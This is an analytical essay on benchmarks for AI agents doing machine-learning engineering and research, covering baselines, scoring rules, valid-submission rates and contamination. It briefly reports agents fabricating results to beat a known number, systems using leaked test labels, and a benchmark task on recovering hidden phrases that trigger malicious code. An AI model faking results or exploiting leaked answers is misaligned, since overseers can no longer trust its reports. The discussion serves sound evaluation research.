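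The increase from 33.9% to 49.0% came with a drop in the number of tasks that GPT-5 solved at least once, from 30 to 27. Each task had only two long runs, compared with four short ones. In the long runs, the agent stopped after 3.4 hours on average, well before the limit.

### False and uneven improvements

Fabricating results is easy in the improving setting because the agent knows the number it has to beat. Moukpe and colleagues used one program to search the code for results typed in by hand, another to check for saved models and realistic training logs, and a language model to examine the record of the whole run. They did not measure how often these checks raise false alarms or miss real cheating, so the zeros for ARG in the table show only that the checks found no cheating. They also did not test which feature of ARG might explain the difference.

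Runs that follow the rules can also produce false improvements. This benchmark uses the number printed in the original paper as the baseline and counts any gain over it as a success. If that number is a typical result of the unchanged code, a second run would beat it about half the time by luck, and the best of three runs would beat it about seven times out of eight. In practice, many published numbers are harder to reach, and three tasks based on the CIFAR image datasets had no successes in 24 runs each. But a small gain on a single task is weak evidence unless someone has also rerun the baseline several times.

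Average gains can also mislead. The five tasks with the largest gains accounted for 58% to 98% of the total improvement, depending on the model, scaffold and run length. The median task showed no improvement in six of the eight combinations. GPT-5 with ARG gained about 10% on average, but that figure is not typical of its results on individual tasks.

### Tuning a program and inventing a method

Lyu and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that most benchmarks for agents reward engineering, in which the agent improves one fixed program by cleaning data, tuning settings and fixing bugs. A new machine-learning method should also work on problems other than the one it was developed for. An agent could raise the accuracy of the forest script by finding a better learning rate for that table without learning anything that would help on another dataset.

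Their benchmark has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. Each task asks for a better version of one component, such as the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. The agent sees the complete code of at least three strong human methods. Several rules are meant to ensure that any gain comes from the component itself:

- The agent can edit only the part of the code that contains the component. This part is just large enough to hold all the established human methods.
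- The evaluation code is fixed, and so are general training settings such as the number of passes through the data. Settings that belong to the method remain open, such as the learning-rate schedule in a task about optimizers.
- If the task involves the design of the model, the evaluator counts the model's adjustable weights and rejects any that is too large.
- Every method has to run in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and good results in one setting cannot make up for failure in another.

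On the benchmark's 100-point scale, the best human methods averaged 42.6. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 with its final submission. An agent that copied the best human method in each task would therefore have beaten every agent in the main experiment while ignoring the instruction to invent something new.

Agents did better in some areas than their average suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 in optimization and theory, compared with 41.3 for the human methods, and also beat them in robotics. Each agent could run only three tests per task, which is very few for research. More attempts might have narrowed the gap but probably would not have closed it everywhere. When the researchers allowed much more search on a few tasks, scores on the easier ones rose and soon levelled off, while scores on a difficult deep-learning task stayed below that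 of the best human method.

The experiments partly support the claim that tuning is easier for agents than invention. When agents were prompted to make engineering improvements instead of developing a new method, the weaker models scored higher, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Giving agents more of the code to edit made their results worse, because they often changed things unrelated to the task. Removing the limit on model size did not consistently raise the average score, but it let some agents beat the best human method just by building a bigger model.

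A further experiment shows why testing in several settings matters. An evolutionary search program received its scores in two of a task's three settings. Those scores held steady or improved, while its score in the hidden third setting fell.

Starting code can also narrow the range of ideas an agent tries. Experts who read the submissions to *MLS-Bench* found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the result as new. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on their continual-learning task and found that every method added a small set of new weights to the model and penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier classes. The researchers think agents often settle on an approach early because of the baselines in the folder.

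A fine-tuning script that runs in 47 seconds instead of 300 is still useful to anyone who needs that script, even if the same changes would not speed up another one. But a gain on one fixed program is evidence of engineering skill. Showing that an agent can invent methods requires tests in settings that the agent did not tune for.

### Weak and strong baselines

The newer version of *FML-bench*, from May 2026, compares ways of searching for improvements. Its 18 tasks cover topics such as privacy, fairness and learning from few examples, and each starts from an established baseline. The researchers tested six agents, all based on GPT-5.4. Each agent had three runs per task and 100 steps per run, for a total of 324 runs.

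The simplest agent, Autoresearch, had an average improvement of 0.192, almost as high as the best agent, The AI Scientist v2, at 0.193. On most tasks, improvement is measured as a share of the range between the worst and best possible scores. The AI Scientist v2 searches a tree of programs in four stages and keeps a journal of its experiments. The other four agents averaged between 0.132 and 0.178, and two of them also use tree search.

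The eight-task version of *FML-bench* found that agents did better on several tasks when they tried a wider variety of programs. The newer study used the same measure of variety and many more runs, but found only a weak correlation (0.094) between variety and performance, which could be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that the simple search did so well because of how often small changes lead to an improvement, which varies between tasks. An agent can make steady progress by keeping each change that helps if such changes are common. The simple search gets stuck when they are rare, because it discards every program that is not immediately better, including some that could have led to a better design after a few more changes. On such tasks, an agent that develops several programs at once is more likely to keep improving.

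They tested this idea with a new agent that starts the same way as Autoresearch and switches to developing several programs once progress stops. It averaged 0.208, the best result in the study. Autoresearch came first on tasks with many opportunities for improvement and sixth on tasks with few, while the new agent was in the top two on both groups.

This is promising but preliminary, because the researchers estimated how common improvements were from the runs of the same six agents whose results they wanted to explain. The new agent's lead of 0.015 is also small. Variation among The AI Scientist v2's three runs on one continual-learning task alone adds an uncertainty of about 0.011 to that agent's overall average.

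The study's figures also show that a low-scoring baseline is not always easy to improve. In the table below, all scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher density means the agents found improvements more easily.

| Task | Baseline score | Density of improvements | Best average gain by one of the six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending an image classifier against poisoned training data | 0.477 | 0.573 | 0.459 |
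| Training one model on data spread across 20 clients | 0.453 | 0.352 | 0.277 |
| Learning handwritten digits a few at a time | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.375 |
| Classifying images with only 200 labelled examples | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| Recognising images unlike the training data | 0.930 | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| Classifying pictures in an unfamiliar style | 0.863 | 0.030 | 0.014 |

The task with 200 labelled examples has the lowest baseline score in the table, but the agents rarely improved it. Its images belong to 100 classes, which leaves an average of two labelled examples per class, so the score is low more because the problem is hard than because the method is poor. The agents improved the poisoned-data baseline by far more, even though its score was much higher to begin with. A baseline's strength is therefore better judged by how few reasonable changes improve it than by its score.

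When the baseline is weak, an agent can do well by quickly making sensible changes and keeping those that work. The result mostly measures competent engineering, and a simple search may be enough. Most experiments on a strong baseline fail, so the agent has to choose them carefully and sometimes pursue an idea that makes the score worse at first. Real gains also tend to be smaller and harder to distinguish from noise, and many agents may score zero. The choice of baseline can therefore change agents' rankings as well as their scores.

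Two tasks in *DeltaML-Bench* ask the agent to improve forecasts on the same electricity-transformer data, 336 time steps ahead, but start from different published methods. In the 6-hour runs, GPT-5 with the ARG scaffold beat one baseline in three of four attempts and the other in none. In the 12-hour runs, it beat both baselines in both attempts. With so few runs, chance could explain the 6-hour difference, but someone who saw only one of those results would judge the agent's ability to improve a forecasting program very differently depending on which one it was.

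## What building a pipeline from scratch measures

An agent that builds from scratch has no baseline to fall back on, so it can use up its whole budget without earning any score.

### One run from start to finish

AIRS-Bench, a benchmark by Lupidi and colleagues, includes a task on mathematical word problems. In one problem, Philip has 87 oranges and 290 bananas and sorts the bananas into 2 groups and the oranges into 93. The question is how many bananas are in each group. The agent gets a description of the task, the data and the evaluation script, but no starting code.

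An agent building a pipeline from scratch first has to interpret the task. Its code must train a model and write a file called `submission.csv`, with a single column named `Answer` and 300 rows in the same order as the test set. The metric is accuracy, so an answer that is off by one gets no credit.

Then it inspects the data. Each training row includes the equation that gives the answer, here 290 ÷ 2, and the type of calculation. The test rows include neither, so a program that uses those columns as inputs would work during training and fail on the test set.

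The agent also has to choose which training rows to hold back for validation. If several problems are variations on one story, it should put them all on the same side of the split, so that the model does not train on near-copies of the validation problems.

Next, the agent chooses a type of model. It could train a pretrained text model to write the number directly, or train it to write the equation and have ordinary code do the arithmetic. The second option makes good use of the extra column.

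A sensible first program trains for a few minutes and writes all 300 answers, so any crashes appear before the agent has used much of its time. The agent should also check the output file, because the scoring function converts every answer to a whole number, and a single blank row could stop it and leave the other 299 answers unscored. Once the file is valid, the agent can use its remaining hours to train longer and try better models.

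This task was very hard for the agents that Lupidi and colleagues tested. They averaged 0.01 on a scale where 0 is the worst valid result and 1 is the best published one, an accuracy of 94.2%.

### Valid runs and good runs

If a benchmark gives failed runs a score of zero, an agent's average score depends on how often it submits something valid and on how good those submissions are. Let $V$ be the valid submission rate and $Q$ the mean score of the valid runs. The expected score $E[S]$ is then

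$$E[S] = V \times Q + (1 - V) \times 0 = VQ.$$

A cautious agent that nearly always finishes a simple program can therefore tie with an ambitious agent that writes better programs but has half of them crash.

| | Valid runs out of 10 | Mean score of valid runs | Average over all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 9 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Ambitious agent | 5 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

If the benchmark supplied a data loader and output code that made every run valid without changing the quality of the models, the cautious agent's score would rise to 0.40 and the ambitious agent's to 0.72. They tied only because they had to write that code themselves.

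*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of earlier systems on MLE-bench, the Kaggle benchmark. R&D-Agent, running on GPT-5, won medals in 35.1% of its attempts, and InternAgent, running on DeepSeek-R1, in 36.4%. But only 53.3% of R&D-Agent's submissions were valid, compared with 96.4% of InternAgent's. Among valid submissions, R&D-Agent's medal rate was about 66% and InternAgent's was about 38%.

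That doesn't prove that R&D-Agent builds much better models. Chan and colleagues' leaderboard splits the results by difficulty, and R&D-Agent was ahead only on the 22 easiest competitions, by 68.2% to 62.1%. If most of its failures were on harder competitions, its valid submissions came from an easier set of tasks, which would raise its $Q$. A fair comparison of quality needs the valid submission rate for each task as well as overall.

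*FML-bench* argues that engineering mistakes can hide good ideas, which is one objection to scoring failures as zero. Whether the zero is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to find out whether an agent can do a job unaided, a program that crashes is useless, however good the idea behind it. But a formatting error reveals little about the quality of a research idea, so a zero is less informative when the aim is to compare ideas. Publishing $V$ and $Q$ separately serves both purposes.

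In their 2024 MLE-bench experiments, Chan and colleagues found that agents made many basic mistakes. Agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, rarely considered how long their code would take, and didn't always use the format checker even though their prompts encouraged it. With the AIDE scaffold, GPT-4o submitted a file in 70.7% of its runs, but a valid file in only 54.9%.

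Newer systems rarely fail in this way, but a valid submission can still contain mistakes. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for Kaggle competitions and some of the mistakes it makes without extra checks. In one case, its program built features from the column it was supposed to predict. Validation accuracy rose from 0.819 to 0.868, while test accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.734. In another competition, the program read the main table but ignored files describing the geometry of each material. Both programs ran and produced valid files, so these errors lowered $Q$ and left $V$ unchanged.

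### MLE-bench: medals in Kaggle competitions

Chan and colleagues chose their 75 competitions from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They excluded community competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They estimated that, not counting training time, an experienced engineer would need under two hours to write a sensible solution for 22 of the 75, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15.

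Kaggle often keeps its test data private, so the researchers made new test sets where necessary, usually from 10% of the public training data. The grader compares the agent's score with the original leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules, which set thresholds based on the number of teams.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
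| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. This is a demanding standard, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions by October 2024. A valid submission that wins no medal scores the same as a crash. The last column below shows the medal rate among valid submissions, which is the overall medal rate divided by the valid submission rate.

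| Model and scaffold, 2024 | Valid submissions | Medals, all attempts | Medals, valid submissions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 51.1% | 7.6% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% | 2% |

The best system, o1-preview with AIDE, won 1.9 times as many medals per attempt as GPT-4o with the same scaffold. Its valid submission rate was 1.5 times as high, and its medal rate among valid submissions was 1.3 times as high. More of its lead therefore came from producing valid submissions than from building better models. In the three GPT-4o rows, the scaffolds had fairly similar valid submission rates, but AIDE's valid submissions were far better. AIDE keeps prompting the model to improve its score, while the other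 two scaffolds often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes.

These results are now history. The table below gives the highest medal rates from 2026, with the conditions that matter for comparing them.

| System | Models | Medal rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.3% | 12 hours; tied for the best leaderboard entry, as of February, that did not declare the use of leaked labels |
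| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% | 24 hours, up to two GPUs |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.7% | 24 hours, one GPU |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 24 hours, one GPU, one run per competition |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 24 hours for most tasks, up to eight experiments at once, one run per competition |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 48 hours, one GPU, one run per competition |
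| Disarray | Four models from three companies | 77.8% | 24 hours; declared the use of leaked test labels |
| Praxist | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0% | 24 hours for most tasks; the best officially graded attempt counts |

The ScienceFlow figure comes from *ScienceFlow* (2026), by a team at Huawei, and the Claude Code and Praxist figures come from *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026). The highest number in the table is the hardest to compare with the others because Li and colleagues let their system make many attempts at each competition and counted the one with the highest official score, after excluding attempts that failed an integrity check. Choosing by test score can make a large difference. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2024), counting the best of eight attempts raised o1-preview's medal rate from 16.9% to 34.1%.

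The benchmark still distinguishes current systems from those of 2024 and 2025, but its medal rate no longer distinguishes the leading systems from one another. Each competition accounts for 1.3 percentage points of that rate. MLEvolve's result on the leaderboard of Chan and colleagues has a standard error of 1.33 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for single runs if the result averages three runs. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so the gap between 70.7% and 73.3% could easily be due to chance.

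The valid submission rate also no longer separates the best systems. Several recent systems in Chen and colleagues' list reach 100%, so their scores differ only in quality. Systems can still improve on the 15 hardest competitions, where Claude Code with Opus 4.8 won medals in 53.3%. Gold medals are also rarer, and ranking systems by gold changes the order. Pro² Agent won gold in 24.0% of competitions in its 24-hour run. A newer version of MLEvolve won gold in 34.7%, although it won fewer medals overall (65.3%) than Pro² Agent.

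Counting medals also adds some noise. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a competition on recognising cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. A submission that scores 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the leaderboard but wins no medal. In the paper's experiments, plain AIDE won gold twice as often as a variant called Fusion (11.8% against 5.9%). But Fusion submitted valid files in 96.1% of its runs, against 78.4% for AIDE, and its average leaderboard position was 10.4 percentile points higher. A percentile score gives credit for a valid but ordinary solution, so reliability affects a percentile ranking more than a medal count.

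Chan and colleagues also list problems with 11 of the 75 competitions. In four of them, files that the agent can read reveal some or all of the test answers. In one of these four, the task is to predict whether strangers will grant a request for free pizza, and the data include a field for the giver's name. In three other competitions, the top score and the median are nearly equal, so tiny differences decide who gets a medal. The researchers have postponed the fixes to a second version because changing the tasks now would invalidate the existing leaderboard.

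### AIRS-Bench: research tasks without baseline code

Lupidi and colleagues published AIRS-Bench in February 2026. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine-learning papers and cover language, mathematics, code, molecules and forecasting. The researchers built about 100 tasks, then chose 20 that gave nearly the same average scores and ranking of agents as the full set.

The study tested 14 agents, each pairing one of six language models with one of three scaffolds. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Devstral-Small and the Code World Model (CWM). Each agent had at least 10 runs per task, and each run could last up to 24 hours on one high-end GPU. All six models are older than those that lead similar benchmarks in late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

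The paper reports the share of valid submissions as 55.1% in the text and 59.3% in a figure caption, and does not explain the difference. One may be the rate across all runs, and the other an average of the rates for individual agents or tasks. These can differ when some agents have more runs than others.

The mean normalized score was 24.1%, where 100% means matching the best published result and a failed run counts as zero. Valid runs averaged roughly 41% to 44%, calculated by dividing the mean by the valid submission rate. If the failed runs had matched that average, the overall score would have closed about a quarter of its gap to the published results. The rest of the gap is due to weak solutions.

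On four tasks, at least one run beat the best published result:

- On classifying how two sentences relate to each other, an agent reached an accuracy of 93.1%, compared with 90.5%. It trained two pretrained language models and used a third, simpler model to combine their outputs.
- On rating how similar two sentences are, an agent's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, compared with 0.85.
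- On working out what a pronoun refers to, an agent reached an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.85.
- On forecasting ride-share data, an agent had an error of 1.153, compared with 1.185.

These gains are real, but some of the published results were easier to beat than others. The ride-share result came from a general forecasting model not fine-tuned on that dataset, while the agent trained a network specifically for it.

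Lupidi and colleagues say they withhold a starting solution "to ensure unbiased evaluation and promote original research". The claim about unbiased evaluation is plausible in one respect, because an agent with no baseline can't simply recombine the methods it was given, which is mostly what agents did in *MLS-Bench*.

But even without a baseline, an agent's training influences which methods it chooses. Nam and colleagues found that AIDE mostly used ResNet, a design from 2015, for image classification. They also found that language models proposed logistic regression, a very simple method, for a competition on detecting toxic comments. A good baseline might have led the agent to something better. Lupidi and colleagues tell their agents which pretrained models are stored locally, which could influence the choice of method almost as strongly as starting code.

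Withholding code can introduce a different bias, because it favours agents that reliably write loaders and output files. Lupidi and colleagues found that being able to submit a valid solution does not always go with being able to submit a good one. Their main experiments include no runs with a baseline, so they can't show which setting ranks agents more fairly. It is safest to conclude that withholding a baseline removes its influence on the agent's choice of method, but the evidence does not show that it makes the evaluation less biased overall.

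### From the first draft to the improving setting

A from-scratch run changes character as soon as the first program works. From then on, the agent has a valid score and tries to beat it, just as it would with a baseline from the benchmark. Scaffolds such as AIDE and AIRA-dojo, which Lupidi and colleagues used for many of their runs, organise the work into three kinds of step:

- **Draft.** The language model writes a complete new program from the task description.
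- **Debug.** If a program crashes, the model gets the error and tries to fix it.
- **Improve.** If a program works, the model changes it to raise its validation score.

Each new program becomes a branch of a tree, and a search rule determines which program to work on next. A greedy rule favours the best program so far. To encourage variety, AIRA-dojo's prompts include other programs from the same part of the tree. During debugging, they also include the whole chain of earlier fixes, so that the model is less likely to repeat one that failed.

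The draft and debug steps mostly determine whether a run earns any score, and the improve step mainly raises the score of a program that already works. Lupidi and colleagues isolated the first draft by comparing a one-shot scaffold, which can only draft, with the greedy version. The greedy agents did much better with both GPT-4o and CWM, but some of that gain probably came from repairing programs that would otherwise have scored zero, rather than from the improve step.

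Chen and colleagues measured the two phases more directly on the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions. They recorded how often an agent's first complete solution was good enough for a medal, and how often at least one of its first five valid solutions was.

| Method | First complete solution | Best of the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coding loop | 12.1% | 30.3% |
| Coding loop with web search beforehand | 28.8% | 36.4% |
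| MARS | 28.8% | 39.4% |
| Pro² Agent | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The plain loop gained most of its medals after the first draft, while Pro² Agent gained most of its medals with the first draft. Before it writes a full program, Pro² Agent measures the data, searches the literature and lists the likely obstacles. The two coding loops and Pro² Agent used the same models and tools, but the MARS results come from earlier public runs with a different model.

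Building the first solution took an average of 2 to 15 minutes, depending on the method, and each run had a budget of 24 hours, so an agent can spend most of a long from-scratch run on improvement. When a benchmark reports only the final score, a reader can't tell whether the agent wrote an excellent first program or spent 23 hours improving a poor one. Recording the first valid score and when the agent reached it would show the difference.

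Even after the agent's first draft works, building from scratch differs from improving a baseline because nobody has checked the agent's draft. If the draft splits the data badly or lets the answers leak into the inputs, every later experiment repeats the mistake. In the example from Nam and colleagues, the agent's validation score improved while its real performance got worse.

### First solutions from a web search

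Not every agent relies on its own knowledge for the first draft. Nam and colleagues built MLE-STAR to start with a web search:

1. The agent searches for models that suit the task and retrieves four of them, each with a description and some example code.
2. It writes a separate program for each model and scores all four on validation data.
3. It starts with the best program and tries adding the others one at a time, averaging their predictions, until the validation score stops rising.
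4. It switches off or changes parts of the combined program to find out which part affects the score most.
5. It tries several new versions of that part, keeps the best one if it helps, and then moves on to another part.

At the end, MLE-STAR also combines complete solutions from parallel runs. Other modules look for leaked answers and unused data files.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of its attempts at the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, compared with 25.8% for AIDE with the same model. MLE-STAR produced valid submissions more often (95.5% of attempts, compared with 78.8%), and a larger share of its valid submissions won medals (about 46%, compared with about 33%). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MLE-STAR won medals in 63.6% of its attempts, and every submission was valid.

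This comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the search, because MLE-STAR also differs from AIDE in how it refines, checks and combines its programs. Chen and colleagues' experiment is more informative. Adding a web search to the plain coding loop raised the medal rate of the first solution from 12.1% to 28.8%. After five solutions the gap had narrowed to about 6 percentage points, so the search seems to have helped most at the start.

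The benchmark still gives MLE-STAR no starting code, so the tasks still count as from-scratch. But the result measures both how well the agent finds and adapts existing code and how well it writes its own. This is a realistic test, since human engineers work in much the same way. How much the agent still has to build depends on what it finds. If it finds an example of how to train a general image model, it still has to write the data loader, the validation code and the output file. A complete public solution to the same competition would amount to a working baseline, but MLE-bench's rules forbid agents to look at such solutions.

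An agent can also get code and advice from its own earlier runs. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes HASTE, a system that stores skills from these runs and reuses them. HASTE won medals in 40.9% of the 22 easiest competitions in a single pass with no stored skills, and in 77.3% over a longer campaign in which it accumulated skills. The campaign had several phases, so extra attempts may explain some of the increase. The task folders were the same in both cases, so a reader who knew only that the benchmark provided no baseline would not know that the agent had stored skills to reuse in one of them.

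A report of a from-scratch result also needs to state whether the agent could search the web, what it was allowed to open, and what it carried over from earlier runs.

### Solutions from memory

A language model may also reproduce a solution from its training data instead of searching for one. Kaggle's competitions are public, and winners often explain their methods in discussion posts. A model trained on those posts may write an excellent first draft for a famous competition and a much worse one for a similar problem inside a company.

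Chan and colleagues tested this objection in two ways with GPT-4o. First, they measured how familiar the model was with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Their measure was the average probability the model gave to each successive piece of the text, which tends to be higher for text seen in training. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. Second, they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide where the competitions came from. The medal rate was 8.4% with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

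They also compared every medal-winning program with the 50 most relevant public notebooks for its competition and found no plagiarism. This check can catch copied code but can miss an agent that remembers the winning strategy and writes new code for it. The check by Nam and colleagues has the same weakness. They asked a language model to compare MLE-STAR's solutions with Kaggle discussions and concluded that the solutions were sufficiently novel.

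The two experiments are good evidence that memory did not inflate GPT-4o's scores by much, but weaker evidence about newer models. GPT-4o failed to produce a valid submission in 45% of its runs with AIDE, so it may often have been unable to carry out a strategy even if it remembered one. An agent that almost always finishes can make better use of what it knows. Rewriting the descriptions also left the data unchanged, and a model could recognise a well-known dataset from its column names. In an early experiment, the researchers found that the base version of GPT-4 could continue the Titanic dataset, used in Kaggle's best-known introductory competition, after seeing only its first few rows.

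Exposure also varies widely between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four recent base models, which are models before their final stages of training. It found that 80.1% of the test questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These figures don't cover Kaggle competitions, but they show why finding no leaks in one model doesn't rule them out in another.

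Some of what a model remembers is engineering skill that a benchmark can fairly count, such as knowing that a certain kind of model works well on medical images. That knowledge helps with new problems, while remembering which trick won a particular competition helps only with that competition. To separate these two kinds of memory, a benchmark needs tasks that appeared after the model's training data ends. Chan and colleagues suggest adding new competitions regularly, but the 75 in the original benchmark have been public since 2024 at the latest, so years of discussion about them have been available for training the newest models.

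## How the baseline enters the score

To average results over different tasks, a benchmark has to put accuracies, errors and running times on a common scale. When agents start from a baseline, the scale usually starts at the baseline's result, so a different baseline can change an agent's score even if the agent's final program stays the same. From-scratch benchmarks have no baseline and start their scales at another point, such as a position on a human leaderboard.

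### Five scoring rules

In the formulas below, $s$ is the agent's result, $b$ is the baseline's and $r$ is the reference solution's, all on a metric where higher is better. In the logarithmic rule, $e$ is the distance between the agent's result and a perfect one, $e_{worst}$ is that distance for the worst run observed, and $e_{pub}$ is that distance for the best published result.

| Rule | Formula | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
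|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage gain | $(s-b)/b$ | Same result as the baseline | Twice the baseline's result, a gain of 100% |
| Pass threshold | 1 if the gain exceeds a set amount, otherwise 0 | Gain too small | Gain large enough |
| Position between baseline and reference | $(s-b)/(r-b)$ | Same result as the baseline | Same result as the reference solution |
| Logarithmic position | $\log(e_{worst}/e)\,/\,\log(e_{worst}/e_{pub})$ | Same result as the worst run | Same result as the best published one |
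| Medal | 1 if the rank earns a medal, otherwise 0 | No medal | Any medal |

For errors and running times, where lower is better, the percentage gain is $(b-s)/b$, so a gain of 100% means the error has fallen to zero.

The medal rule, which MLE-bench uses, ignores starting code altogether.

### Percentage gain and its ceiling

Moukpe and colleagues calculate each run's gain over the number in the original paper and count any loss as zero. Kampa and colleagues get their baseline from one run of the supplied script. They average an agent's valid runs on each task, leave out failed runs and let losses count.

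In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) also let the score fall when the agent did worse than the starting script, and they averaged eight runs per task before making the comparison. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train a small language model for machine-learning engineering, then tested it on ten MLE-bench competitions it had not seen in training and three tasks it had. MLE-bench supplies no code for its competitions, so measuring gains over a starting script turned them into tests of improving a baseline.

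If the best possible result is 1, as with accuracy, the largest possible gain is $(1-b)/b$. This ceiling falls quickly as the baseline improves.

| Task | Baseline accuracy | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying small images into 200 classes (Kampa and colleagues) | 0.343 | 192% |
| Sorting news articles into four topics (Kampa and colleagues) | 0.793 | 26% |
| Recognising gestures from Wi-Fi signals (Moukpe and colleagues) | 0.9394 | 6.5% |

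No program can improve on the baseline's accuracy by 10% if that accuracy is above $1/1.1$, or about 0.909. Under a 10% threshold like the one in *MLAgentBench*, even a perfect program would fail the Wi-Fi task. Moukpe and colleagues avoid this by counting any gain as a success.

Their averages still give such tasks very little weight. On the Wi-Fi task, one of GPT-5's four 6-hour runs with the ARG scaffold beat the baseline. The other three counted as zero and the average gain was 1.35%, so the successful run gained about 5.4%, reaching about 99% accuracy and removing roughly five-sixths of the baseline's errors. On a news summarisation task, the same agent's average gain was 79%. The baseline for that task scores only 27.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. The summarisation task therefore adds nearly 60 times as much to the agent's overall average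 as the Wi-Fi task.

The results of Kampa and colleagues show the same effect. Claude Opus 4.7 raised accuracy on the image task from 0.343 to 0.690, a gain of 101%. GPT-5.5 raised accuracy on the news task from 0.793 to 0.932, a gain of 17.5%. But GPT-5.5 removed a larger share of its baseline's errors, 67% compared with 53% for Opus 4.7. The image task alone accounts for almost half of Opus 4.7's overall score on the seven tasks.

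The model that Liu and colleagues trained had an average gain of 16.4%, compared with 21.0% for the best agent based on GPT-5. Three of the 13 tasks account for about three-quarters of the 16.4%. On another task, jigsaw, no agent had an average gain above 0.35%. The starting script for jigsaw may already have been close to the best achievable score. If so, the task can lower an agent's overall average but hardly raise it.

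### Losses and failed runs

On metrics where lower is better, a gain can't exceed 100%, but a loss has no limit. On a leaf-classification task, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the AIDE scaffold had an average gain of −84% across its runs, with a standard deviation of 223 percentage points, so at least one run must have more than doubled the baseline's error.

This one task lowered the agent's average over all 13 tasks to 11.35%, just below the 11.40% of DeepSeek-R1 with the same scaffold. If Liu and colleagues had counted negative task averages as zero, Gemini would have led by 18.3% to 12.5%. A floor at zero prevents one very bad result from deciding a comparison, but the overall average then no longer shows how bad that result was.

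*MLRC-Bench* keeps more of this information by sorting runs into eight levels. Its four lowest levels distinguish between

- a run with no valid output;
- a run that works on the development data but produces nothing valid on the test data;
- a valid run that never beats the baseline;
- a run that beats the baseline on the development data but not on the test data.

With a floor at zero, and failed runs also counted as zero, all four would get the same score.

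The treatment of failed runs can change which model ranks first. In the main results of Kampa and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 leads with an average gain of 30.2%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 29.3% and GPT-5.5 at 28.7%. But Opus 4.7 had one failed run and Sonnet 4.6 had two, while GPT-5.5 had none. If each failed run counted as a gain of zero, the score for submitting the script unchanged, GPT-5.5 would lead at 28.7%, and both Claude models would drop to about 27.3%.

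### Distance to a reference solution

*RE-Bench* and *MLRC-Bench* both score an agent by where its result falls between the baseline and a strong human solution, and *MLRC-Bench* multiplies that score by 100. *MLRC-Bench* uses this relative score because some official baselines are stronger than others.

They also report percentage gains for the same runs, which change the ranking.

| Model | Average share of the gap closed | Average percentage gain |
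|---|---|---|
| Gemini (experimental, December 2024) | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 20.6% |
| o3-mini | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.2% | 31.9% |

Claude ranks last under one scoring rule and first under the other, mostly because of two of the seven tasks. One task is to recover hidden phrases that make a language model write malicious code, and its baseline does little better than guessing. Claude improved on that baseline by 248% and the top human entry by 621%, so Claude closed only 40% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. The other task is to make a model forget some of its training data. Claude did 59% worse than the baseline, while the top human entry did only 62% better, so Claude scored −95 on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the top human entry is 100.

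Each ranking depends heavily on one task. Without the hidden-phrase task, Claude's average percentage gain would be −4%. Without the forgetting task, Claude would have closed 9.7% of the gap on average, almost the same as Gemini's 9.9%.

Dividing by the human gain corrects for a weak baseline if people also found it easy to beat. But the score then depends on how good the top human entry was, and it becomes unstable when that entry is only slightly better than the baseline. If the baseline's accuracy is 0.80 and the top human entry's is 0.81, a chance difference of half a percentage point in the agent's accuracy changes the score by 50 points out of 100.

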